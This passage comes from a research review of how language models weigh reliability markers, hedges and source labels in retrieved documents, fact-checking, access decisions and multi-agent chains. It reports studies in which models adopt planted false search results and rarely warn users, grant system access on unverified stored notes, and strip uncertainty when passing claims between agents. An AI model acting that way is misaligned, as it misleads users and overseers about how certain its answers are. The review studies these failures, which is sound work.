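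A model can rank sources consistently and still prefer one only slightly over another. Gemma 3 4B favored a table from a government source by 29.6 points over a table with no source, but by only 3.4 points over one from a social media user. Having a named source affected this model's preference far more than the kind of source did.

Repetition easily overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues started with a government agency's table and a conflicting table from a social media user, then strengthened the case for the user's table in three ways.

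| Addition to the prompt | Is there new evidence? | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| A second user's identical table | Yes, if the users are independent | 33.9 points |
| A second user's name above the first user's table | Yes, if the users are independent | 6.2 points |
| A second copy of the first user's table | No | 30.0 points |

An ideal reasoner would treat the first two additions alike and ignore the third. The models instead responded mainly to the number of copies. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models sided with social media against the government, even when both copies came from the same user. When one table appeared under two names, they still sided with the government. This is a serious weakness in RAG, because a web search for a rumour often returns many copies of one original post.

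Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference for the government. They tested this only on the same kind of table, so it may not work on ordinary web pages.

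These prompts don't show which table is right, so a cautious model might decline to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, and the other four gave it between 40% and 56%. Naming the sources had no consistent effect on this average, raising it from 46% to 56% in Qwen 2.5 14B and lowering it from 59% to 46% in the 32B version.

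The study also asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. Their answers usually matched their rankings in the table task, and were more emphatic. But in 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the direct answer significantly contradicted the model's behavior. A developer who asks a model which sources it trusts will therefore sometimes be misled about how it treats them.

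The models were all older open-weight models and answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The reasoning models in the SMeL Test were much better than the others at choosing between sources, so they might also be less easily swayed by copies.

### Labels that should make no difference

A model can respond to a label without understanding what it implies about reliability. Abolghasemi's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (2026), tested the effect of labels that gave no useful information. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from retrieved passages and cited the ones they had used. Only one passage per question contained the answer. Some passages were written by people, and others were rewrites by Llama 3 that kept the same information. The passages had the correct tag ("Human" or "LLM"), the wrong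 tag, or no tag.

All three models were more likely to cite passages tagged "Human", whoever had written them. In one setting, a person had written the passage with the answer and Llama 3 had rewritten the others. The precision of Llama 3's citations (the share that pointed to the right passage) was 53.5% without tags, 59.9% with correct tags and 44.8% with swapped tags. Overall, the thesis reports that authorship labels changed citation quality by 3% to 18%.

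The answers hardly changed, so a test that scored only answers would have missed most of the effect. In the same setting, Llama 3 answered correctly 79.0% of the time with correct tags and 76.2% with swapped ones. On this set of questions, no model's accuracy varied by more than 2.8 points between tagging conditions.

These models had been told to cite the passages that contained the answer, so it was irrelevant whether a human or an AI wrote them. AI authorship can still be a good reason to doubt what a passage claims, since language models invent facts. If an irrelevant tag can move citation precision by 15 points, a similar shift after adding "verified" to a passage would not prove that the model had considered the verification, because it might just cite passages with favorable-sounding tags more often. An experiment on reliability tags therefore needs an irrelevant tag for comparison.

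Labels can also affect parts of the output that have little to do with belief, such as emotional tone. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) found that models' tone became much more positive when the prompt confirmed that a false headline was false, but changed little when it confirmed that a true headline was true. The models evidently responded to the label, but this does not show how they would use it to answer a question.

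### Fact-checking with conflicting sources

In fact-checking, a model reads evidence about a claim and gives a verdict. If "not enough evidence" is one of the possible verdicts, the model can respond to a label or hedge by choosing it, for example when the only support for a claim is a hedged report from a poor source. However, some of the main datasets remove this option.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such dataset, CONFACT. One of its claims is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returned a Mehr News Agency article saying the comments had "reportedly persuaded" him to quit, and a BBC article in which Pogba called such reports "total fake". Both the word "reportedly" and the agency's reputation give a careful reader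 reason to doubt the Mehr article.

The researchers kept claims with a clear verdict of true or false and turned each one into a yes-or-no question. The larger of their two sets has 611 questions for which GPT-4 found conflicting web pages. The smaller has 287 for which human annotators confirmed the conflict. Three open models answered from the most relevant paragraphs, with or without a description of each source's reliability based on ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The descriptions put the reliability marker in the input, so it did not depend on the model's memory of the outlet. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers.

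| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral | Always answering "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 611 questions, no description | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 79.5% |
| 611 questions, with description | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| 287 questions, no description | 70.0% | 77.7% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| 287 questions, with description | 72.8% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 82.2% |

Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, but only by 0.7 to 2.8 points. On the smaller set, that is two to eight more correct answers. Most of the claims are false, so a program that always answered "No" would have been more accurate than every model on that set. Accuracy is thus a poor guide, and the researchers also report macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally. They mention a ten-point macro-F1 improvement for Llama 3.1 on the larger set, but the improvement there is at most 3.2 points when only the descriptions change and the method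 of answering stays the same.

These results probably understate how much a description could help. Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated some of the sources, and paragraphs from those sources carried a note that the information was missing. When a language model wrote descriptions for the unrated sources, Llama 3.1's accuracy on the smaller set rose to 74.9%, almost five points above its score without descriptions, though the other two models gained less. Showing the descriptions to the model worked better than using them beforehand to filter or rank the documents.

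People also often found the evidence hard to judge. Human annotators had rated about 70% of the misleading sources as trustworthy. Four researchers who answered some of the questions were right 49.5% of the time without descriptions and 50.3% with ratings from the website. Both scores were low partly because the researchers often replied that they were unsure. They saw only 20 claims, too few to show whether the ratings helped them.

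### What predicts the use of real evidence

CONFACT supplies a marker that most web pages lack. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset for studying markers as they occur naturally. It pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with passages found by web search. One retrieved article supports only tentatively the claim that blood pressure tracking apps can replace a cuff, since it describes an app that is "still in testing" and "could essentially replace" the traditional cuff.

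Crowdworkers judged whether each of the 5,490 passages supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide. About half of the passages had no clear stance or were insufficient. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, then chose "True", "False" or "None", first without the passage and again with it. Unlike CONFACT, this test let a model answer that the evidence did not settle the claim.

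The researchers measured how far a passage moved each model in the direction that the crowdworkers said it should. For each of the three verdicts, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction, and the average of the three results was the passage's score. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, so "False" should become more likely and "True" and "None" less likely. If "False" rises from 30% to 65%, it has risen by 35 of a possible 70 points, which counts as 0.5. If "True" falls from 50% to 25% and "None" from 20% to 10%, each has lost half of its probability, which also counts as 0.5, so the passage scores 0.5. A score of 1 means the model followed the passage completely, and a negative score means it moved the wrong way.

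Finally, they checked which properties of a passage were associated with high scores. They used a word list to find hedges and looked up the reliability of each website in lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, which did not cover 26% of the passages. The input included the hedges but not the reliability ratings, so a model would have had to infer a site's reliability from the passage itself.

No single property, including hedging and the website's reliability, predicted the scores well. References to outside sources also made little difference. One of the better predictors was whether the passage came from a fact-checking site. Among passages that refuted the claim, those from fact-checking sites had higher scores. Hagström and colleagues suggest that fact-checking articles are more assertive and address the claim directly. If so, the models may have responded to how fact-checkers write rather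 than to their reputation.

This result doesn't show that models ignore hedges. The word list flags a passage that contains a hedge anywhere, even in a sentence unrelated to the claim. The main analysis also includes only passages that the crowdworkers thought clearly supported or refuted the claim. They would probably have judged many heavily hedged passages insufficient, so the analysis leaves out the cases in which a hedge should matter most. Hedged passages also differ from unhedged ones in length, topic and many other ways, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the hedge or be mistaken for one.

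DRUID is nevertheless a useful check on laboratory results. The researchers compared it with two artificial datasets, whose passages contained fewer hedges than real ones and contradicted the models' own answers more often. In one of these datasets, 97% of supporting passages conflicted with the answers Llama 3.1 had given without evidence, compared with 58% in DRUID. The models also followed supporting passages less closely in DRUID than in the artificial datasets. An effect measured on short, artificial passages may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary web pages.

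### Misleading evidence without a label

Much of what a web search finds has no marker of reliability. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates and 16,331 Reddit posts about them. The posts aren't labeled for reliability, so a model has to infer from their style and content that they are casual remarks by strangers. The prompt warned only that the documents might be irrelevant or incorrect.

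Without any posts, the five models judged between 61% and 75% of the claims correctly. With the five posts that a search program ranked highest, their accuracy fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. With a single "misleading" post instead, it fell to between 28% and 46%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The way the researchers defined "misleading" partly explains why the last result is so bad. They had GPT-4 read each post and judge the claim, and they classed the post as misleading if GPT-4's verdict was wrong. A model that reasons like GPT-4 will therefore do badly on these posts. Some of the posts may not even have caused the error, since GPT-4 might have got the claim wrong without reading anything. Only 788 of the claims have a misleading post, and they are probably harder than average, so comparing them with all the claims exaggerates the harm. The fall of 1 to 6 points is a better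 estimate of how retrieving Reddit posts affects a fact-checking system.

Some of the posts are also not misleading in any ordinary sense. One post, for a claim about insulin for Medicare patients that the dataset counts as true, is titled "My dad is spending $700/mo on insulin". It may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence about a national program because it concerns one person, and a label such as "unverified" would not convey that.

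A smaller study shows why such experiments need a control. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o three false passages about questions it had answered correctly on its own, and it got 57% of them wrong. It also got 38% wrong when given three Wikipedia passages chosen to support the right answer. The falsehoods therefore explain only about a third of the errors. The rest may have come from passages that were incomplete or irrelevant.

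Neither study can show whether models use markers, because the passages had none. They do give an idea of how strongly a plausible passage can pull a model away from a correct answer, an effect that a warning label would have to counteract.

### Experiments that change only the tag

Few experiments on retrieval keep the passage the same and change only the marker. The SMeL Test changes the writing style along with the web address. CONFACT's descriptions add a lot of text, some of which might mention the disputed claim. DRUID compares different passages. *Whose Facts Win?* isolates the source, but it uses bare tables and includes no hedges or verification tags. Other researchers have trained models to use credibility labels, which shows what training can add but not what models do without it.

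Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, come closest to running the missing experiment. They had models answer factual questions by searching the web, and replaced the correct answer in the search results with a plausible false one. For example, the results for a question about the German chancellor named Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the office. The researchers tagged the false results in various ways and told the models to take the tags into account. The table shows the average adoption rate for six models, which is how often they gave the false answer.

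| Tag on the false results | Adoption |
|---|---|
| No tag | 75.4% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |

The best comparison is between "Low" and "High", because the runs without tags also lacked the instruction to consider them, and that instruction may have had its own effect. For example, adoption by gpt-oss-20b fell from 81.4% without a tag to 74.6% with the tag "High", which is very unlikely to have made the results seem more doubtful. Adoption differed between "Low" and "High" by an average of 4.6 points, ranging from 0.9 for GPT-5.4 mini to 7.4 for gpt-oss-20b.

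Differences this small could be noise, since models often change their answers for no good reason. In one comparison in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), changing how the questions were presented altered 11 answers, of which five became correct and five became wrong. Repeating the same prompt altered four. But all six models that Yang and colleagues tested adopted fewer false answers with a "Low" tag than with a "High" one. If the tag had no effect, this would happen about once in 64 tries, so the effect is probably real.

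The effect is also much too small. Raising the stated reliability from 0.10 to 0.95 increased adoption by only 2.2 points, and adoption rates for the four source names were within 1.3 points of one another. A model that took "0.10" at face value should have looked for other evidence or told the user that the answer was doubtful. In the main runs, which had no tags, models that passed on a false result from a search or a calculation warned the user in only 4.2% of those answers.

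The experiment has two limitations. The models wrote their own search queries, so the text around the false answer could vary between runs, although the false answer stayed the same. And every tagged result was false, so the experiment can't show whether "Low" would also have made the models reject correct results, or whether "High" would have helped them accept correct ones.

Hedges have had larger effects outside question answering. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), models used a stored note to decide whether to grant someone access to a system. They usually granted access when the note stated that the person was an administrator, but seldom when it contained a plain hedge such as "may be". They responded less predictably to "reportedly" and "I heard". One model treated a claim introduced by "I heard" as fact, and another ignored the note altogether.

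In a similar setting, *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that the warning "unconfirmed" worked at least as well as "unverified", while a phrase that only attributed the claim to the requester was weaker. Models may have more trouble in general interpreting labels that give a claim's source. Turkish marks hearsay with a verb ending, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which the source's credibility consistently affected how people used this ending, but affected models' use of it inconsistently and often in the opposite direction.

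The access decisions and the search experiment may have had different results because the models had different options when in doubt. Refusing access is a normal and safe response to an unconfirmed claim. A model that has to name the German chancellor has no equally natural way to act on its doubt, and even a poor source may seem better than no answer. This would also explain why o3 ignored fan fiction when it also had *Britannica* and repeated it when it did not. But the access experiments also used single short claims rather than long search results, so the length of the text could matter just as much.

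## When they conflict, does a model follow the marker or its own confidence?

When a model answers a question, both the marker and the model's own confidence usually affect the answer. Models are less likely to accept a document's claim when they were already fairly sure of a different answer, but the claim's source and wording still affect how often they accept it. Adding the two influences on the log-odds scale describes this fairly well, although many models seem to give their own confidence too little weight. But when a model rewrites text, its opinion of a claim seems almost unrelated to whether it makes the claim firmer or weaker.

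### Three hypotheses

The confidence-only hypothesis is that a model ignores the marker and expresses the certainty it had before it read the text. The marker-only hypothesis is that the marker alone sets the certainty of the answer. The additive hypothesis is that the marker determines how much evidence the text provides, and that the model adds this evidence to the log-odds of its own confidence.

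Suppose a strong marker should multiply the odds that a claim is true by 20, and a weak marker should multiply them by 2. The table shows the probability the model should then give the claim under each hypothesis. A marker-only model always starts from even odds.

| Own confidence in the claim | Marker | Confidence-only | Marker-only | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Strong | 90% | 95% | 99% |
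| 90% | Weak | 90% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | Strong | 10% | 95% | 69% |
| 10% | Weak | 10% | 67% | 18% |

In the additive column, replacing the weak marker with the strong one adds 2.3 to the log-odds, regardless of the model's prior confidence in the claim. This raises the probability by 51 percentage points if that confidence was low, but by only about 5 if it was already high.

An ideal reasoner would follow the additive pattern, provided the text is independent of what the reasoner already knows. A real model's knowledge of a claim may distort its reading of the marker, as seems to have happened when Nguyen and Salim asked models about users' false beliefs. A model might also ignore both the marker and its own confidence and accept whatever claim it is shown.

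### Confident models resist documents more

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) provided early evidence that a model's own confidence matters. Six models answered 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one that contained the answer, which had been changed in many cases. For example, GPT-4o initially gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation (the reference answer was 30 mg). It switched when the document's figure was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

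For three of the models, the researchers could read the probability of the first answer. On all six topics, the models chose the document's answer less often when that probability was higher. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a model that was ten percentage points surer of its first answer chose the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often. This is hard to reconcile with the marker-only hypothesis, but the document still had a large influence. When their first answers were right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time.

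The slopes do not show that confident models gave the documents less weight, because preference for the document would fall as confidence rose even if the weight stayed the same. For example, if there are only two possible answers, the model's first answer and the document's, and every document adds 3 to the log-odds of its answer, the document's answer ends up with a probability of 95% when the model was 50% sure of its own, 69% when it was 90% sure, and 17% when it was 99% sure. The nearly constant shift that Guo and colleagues found for hints would therefore produce a downward slope.

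The models' confidence was also not a very good guide to whether they were right. GPT-4o gave its first answers an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% of them were correct. Its probabilities still contained information that it had failed to use. Wu and colleagues ranked them separately for answers given with and without a document, then chose whichever answer to each question had the higher rank. On questions where either the first answer or the document was right, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, when the document was right, this method kept a wrong first answer more often (8.5% of the time instead of 2.1%).

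*ClashEval* varied the answers in the documents but did not add hedges or reliability labels. It is evidence about one of the two inputs.

### How much weight own confidence keeps

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* estimates the weight of a model's own confidence directly. In its main experiment, nine models solved arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15. The researchers first measured how probable each model considered various wrong answers, such as 137 instead of 127. They then showed one of these answers as a user's statement or a tool's result and measured the probabilities again. They fitted the results with a simple equation:

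log-odds after = w × log-odds before + evidence

The log-odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one, and w is the weight of the model's earlier opinion. An ideal reasoner would have a w of 1, but the nine models' weights were only 0.20 to 0.65.

A model that gives low weight to its own confidence can reverse its decision. Suppose a model considers its own answer nine times as likely as a tool's, and the tool's report multiplies the odds of the tool's answer by five. If the model gives its own confidence full weight, the odds are 9 to 5 in favor of its own answer. With a weight of 0.4, the 9 becomes 2.4 (9 to the power of 0.4), so the odds are 5 to 2.4 in favor of the tool's answer, a probability of 67%.

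The weight a model gave its earlier opinion also depended on where the suggestion came from. It was between 0.30 and 0.85 for a user's statement and between 0.00 and 0.44 for a tool's result, and it was lower for the tool in every model. Gemma 4 E4B kept 0.60 of its earlier opinion after a user's statement and none of it after a tool's result. So the tool's label both added evidence for the suggested answer and made the model discount what it had thought before. The second effect departs from the additive hypothesis. An ideal reasoner who trusted the tool more would give its report more weight as evidence, but would not disregard other reasons for doubt.

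The same experiments count against both of the simpler hypotheses. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers that it had not produced itself, so its earlier opinion mattered. Wording mattered too, and a claimed calculation seems to have counted for more than the user's plain statement of belief. All nine models accepted a wrong answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 points. In eight of the nine, the acceptance rate for hedged reports fell between the other two.

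### Why the estimates disagree

These weights seem to contradict Guo and colleagues' results. A constant shift in log-odds means that w is 1, and they estimated w to be between 0.9 and 1.1 for answers the model had initially given a probability of 10% to 90%.

The methods differ in several ways that could matter. Guo and colleagues let their models reason in writing and counted the final answers, while the arithmetic estimates come from the probabilities a model assigned to answers without working through the problem. Reasoning may let a model reconstruct its earlier opinion. The arithmetic experiment also included answers the models had considered extremely unlikely, and it compared several suggestions for the same problem instead of different questions. It is unclear which of these differences is responsible. Treating either figure as a general property of language models would be a mistake,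 especially since w varied from 0.17 to 0.64 between tasks in Llama 3.3 70B alone.

Two equally confident answers can also differ in how easily they change. Li and colleagues presented coin tosses to models as a list or as a summary, then added sixteen new tosses. Even when the list and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate, the new tosses moved it 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list in four of six models. In a fifth model, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary.

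### When a model ignores both

In another task, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gave models a list of logical conditions and asked them to make every condition true by setting each variable to true or false. Such problems are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. When the prompt included a suggested solution that broke some conditions, each of the twelve models tested adopted it at least 93% of the time.

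Most of the models could find the fault when asked. Qwen3 32B rejected every bad solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the problem. The source of the solution hardly mattered. Ministral 3B adopted 99.8% of the solutions when a tool had supplied them and 99.0% when a user had.

These models often had no good alternative to the suggestion, since Ministral 3B could solve only 2.6% of the problems unaided. They could still have checked the suggestion and admitted that they had no solution. More reasoning may help. When Gemma 4 31B's replies to related tasks in physics and biology were split into thirds by amount of reasoning, it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the third with the least and 21% in the third with the most. Unlike Gemma, ten of the twelve models barely used the space they had for reasoning.

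### Markers against a known fact

The arithmetic experiments mainly varied the source of a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) varied the wording more widely. They turned each of 3,462 facts into a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of France", and worded each falsehood in 19 ways. They then asked 18 open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, whether the fact was true and whether the falsehood was true. They counted a model as persuaded only if it rejected the fact and accepted the falsehood.

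Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms, while weak wording ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes") were among the least. If the models had relied only on their own confidence, the wording should not have mattered.

But some other results make it doubtful that the models were weighing evidence. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were unusually persuasive, and so were sentences in the style of an adult talking to a small child, although neither phrasing is evidence that a claim is true. The hedge may have worked partly because it weakens a claim and partly because any change of wording can affect these models. The study also treated the true answer as the model's prior answer, which is reasonable for the capital of France but less so for obscure facts and a model with one billion parameters.

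Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, varying measured confidence and stated reliability together. Their main questions asked the model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The prompt then gave a fictional second model's answer and stated that model's accuracy, which was between 50% and 100%.

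If there are only two options and the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, the model should ideally switch when the adviser disagrees and its stated accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model is 80% sure and the adviser who disagrees is 70% accurate, the odds that the model is right fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, so it should keep its answer with 63% confidence. If the adviser is 90% accurate, the model's confidence in its original answer should drop to 31%, so it should switch.

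The models departed from this ideal in two ways. As an earlier section noted, they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer relative to advice that agreed with it. They also changed their answers less often when the prompt showed their first answer, even though this gave them no new evidence about the city. Across all conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. A model may therefore look more confident in a conversation than it was, simply because its earlier answer is still in the prompt.

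### Why a fixed rule does badly

Developers sometimes try to settle these conflicts in advance by making a model either follow its documents or trust its memory. Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no such rule can be right everywhere. They score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. A fixed rule's average score rises or falls in a straight line as the share of correct documents changes. In their tests with a Qwen model, most methods that read the documents scored 64 to 72 when the documents were correct and −57 to −74 when they were not. Such a method may be the best choice when the documents come from a well-edited encyclopedia but perform terribly when they come from a forum.

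How strongly a document and the model disagree doesn't show which of them is wrong, because the disagreement can be equally strong in either case. A system needs evidence about each, along with an estimate of how often its documents are right, such as their stated reliability.

Pham and Tran also found that models often fail to use their own knowledge when deciding. They selected questions that a model answered correctly from memory, then supplied incorrect information. Although the instructions allowed the models to use what they knew, the Qwen model answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.0%. Llama mostly declined to answer, which is a fairly sensible response to a conflict. Having the models write down relevant facts before answering raised the figures to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

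Their full system attaches a confidence to each of these facts and shifts the log-odds of the document's answer according to how often documents are right. When given the correct rate, it matched or beat the best alternative at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. But the researchers entered the rate as a setting, not as a sentence in the prompt. The result therefore shows how much a reliability marker could help a system that combines it properly with the model's knowledge, but not that a model would do this by itself.

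### Does belief explain changes in certainty?

Summaries and paraphrases also test the confidence-only hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis predicts that a model will strengthen claims it believes and weaken claims it doubts. The ChatGPT headlines about climate change and vaccines seemed to fit this prediction, but they were only one pair.

Belem and colleagues tested the idea on their scientific sentences. They asked models whether they supported or opposed each claim and how certain they were, and combined the answers into one score. They then compared this score with how much certainty the model added or removed when it rewrote the sentence. Kendall's tau between the two was about −0.1, where 1 would mean that the claims a model supports more strongly always gain more certainty, −1 that they always gain less, and 0 that there is no tendency either way.

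This result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, which predicts a clearly positive number. If models replaced a scientist's certainty with their own, their beliefs should have predicted whether the stated certainty rose or fell. When a model changes "suggests" to "shows", its own agreement with the claim is probably not the reason in most cases.

A weaker effect of belief could still exist. Both measurements are noisy, which pulls the correlation toward zero, and the models' stated beliefs may differ from the probabilities that guide their writing. Scientists also tend to write more firmly about well-supported findings. If models believe those findings more, the claims they believe are already worded firmly and have less room to gain certainty, which could hide a real tendency to strengthen them. A better test would give the model matched claims with the same hedge, some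 of which it believes and some of which it doubts.

The result does not support the marker-only hypothesis either, because a model that followed only the source's markers would have kept the original certainty, and these models often changed it. The result also covers only rewriting. A model could paraphrase a sentence without using its own beliefs and still use them when asked whether the sentence is true.

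### Whose doubt does a hedge in the output express?

Suppose a model reads the unverified post about the bridge and replies that the bridge "may have closed". The "may" could come from the post's wording or its "unverified" tag. It could also reflect the model's own uncertainty, since the model had no other information about the bridge, or a habit of using "may" in most answers about road closures. A reply such as "an unverified post says it closed" is easier to interpret because it attributes the doubt to a source.

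If hedges reliably tracked a model's own confidence, a researcher could at least estimate how much hedging to expect without the marker. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that hedges track confidence only roughly. They worked out what each phrase meant for each model instead of assuming that models use "probably" as people do. For each statement containing a phrase, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured how many were consistent with the statement. They then averaged this figure over all the statements containing that phrase.

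They did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Within one set, the average for a phrase predicted the model's confidence in new statements with an error of 8 to 16 percentage points. When they applied the averages to a different set, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. The phrases' averages were also close together, so a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" conveyed little about how sure it was.

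Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across sets of questions. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and much of the consistency came from that. When they left it out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so for these models a hedge seems to mean mainly "less sure than usual".

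Models often don't hedge when they should. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a crucial detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed at the rest. Across both versions, they hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones.

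So hedges were only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed from the wording which was wrong, you would succeed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even when a question was missing a detail, the models hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% when the question was complete, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

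The 75.3% figure has several limitations. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some answers classed as unhedged contained words that would normally count as hedges. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged qualifications. More importantly, the study compared hedges with correctness rather than with the models' confidence, because the service that ran the models did not return their probabilities. When a model is sure of a wrong answer and states it firmly, its wording can still match its confidence.

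These models hedged between 11% and 25% of their answers even though none of the questions came with a document, so every hedge must have come from something other than an input marker. A hedged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used a marker. If an experimenter gave similar models documents tagged "unverified" and they hedged 20% of their answers, the tags might have had no effect.

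## Do markers survive when claims pass through several steps or agents?

Markers written into ordinary prose often disappear within a few steps. Separate labels last longer, and in one test of stored memories they prevented most wrong actions. But models can copy a label from step to step without relying on the claim any less.

Markers are harder to preserve through a chain than through a single rewrite because each step usually sees only the previous step's output. If one agent (a model handling part of a larger task) leaves out that the bridge closure rests on an unverified post, the next agent might have its own doubts, but it can't learn that the post was unverified. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, therefore distinguish passing uncertainty on from estimating it afresh. An agent that nearly chose a different route and one that never considered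 any other can hand over identical instructions, so the recipient can't tell the two cases apart. When Shi and colleagues added an uncertainty signal to the handover, overconfidence fell in every model they tested. A bare score may not be enough, though, because it leaves out the alternatives a later step would need to revise the decision (*LProp*, 2026).

### How small losses add up

If each step keeps a marker with probability 0.9, the chance that it survives five steps is 0.9^5, or about 59%. After ten steps it is 35%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so a marker that has survived four steps is no more likely than any other to survive the next. Real markers probably differ in how likely they are to survive. Suppose half of the markers are so prominent that every step keeps them, and each step keeps each of the others with probability 0.8. The first step still keeps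 90% of all the markers, but 66% survive five steps instead of 59%.

Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase X-ray sentences repeatedly, and losses also grew more slowly than they would if each round were independent. Claude Haiku 4.5's inflation rate rose from 20% after the first round to 40% after five, whereas five independent rounds at 20% would have produced a rate of 67%.

### Unsupported claims in a chain of five agents

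In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou passed claims through five agents in a row. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and were all labeled "not enough info", meaning the evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one. The researchers used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, running either the same model at every stage or all five in a fixed order.

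In the text-only version, an agent received only the previous agent's summary. In the structured version, it received and returned a record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and its transmission history. No agent received new evidence. A classifier compared each output with the original claim and labeled them equivalent if each implied the other.

| Chain | Equivalent after stage 1 | Equivalent after stage 5 | Unsupported share of the text after stage 5 |
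|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 74.7% | 62.7% | 31.1% |
| Five models, text only | 93.5% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| One model, structured | 98.1% | 97.0% | 2.1% |
| Five models, structured | 100% | 95.7% | 2.9% |

The text-only chains with one model had their largest loss at the first stage. If every stage had been as damaging as the first, only 23% of the claims would have stayed equivalent. In the mixed chain, the largest drop came at stage four, where Mistral 7B took over and the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. The researchers tried only one order, so the drop may be due more to Mistral or its position than to mixing models.

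These figures measure changes in what the claims said, not how many markers disappeared. The text-only agents never saw the label "not enough info", so they had no marker to lose. The measure could even penalize a summary for adding "this could not be verified", since that might count as a change, while a summary that repeated the claim word for word, and so presented it as verified, would get a perfect score.

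### What the structured records show

The structured records did contain a marker. In the single-model chains, 84% to 94% of outputs at each stage returned the complete record correctly. In the mixed chain, the figure was at least 99.7% at every stage except Mistral's, where it was 64.6%.

However, the researchers compared each output with the record the agent had received, so an error at one stage did not count against the next. This is why the fifth model could score 99.9% right after Mistral. At most 64.6% of the claims in the mixed chain can have passed the checks at every stage. For the single-model chains, multiplying the five rates gives about 60%, close to the 59% in the worked example. If the failures were not independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 84%. The support status alone may have survived more often, because an agent also failed if it miscounted the transmissions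 or returned a badly formatted record.

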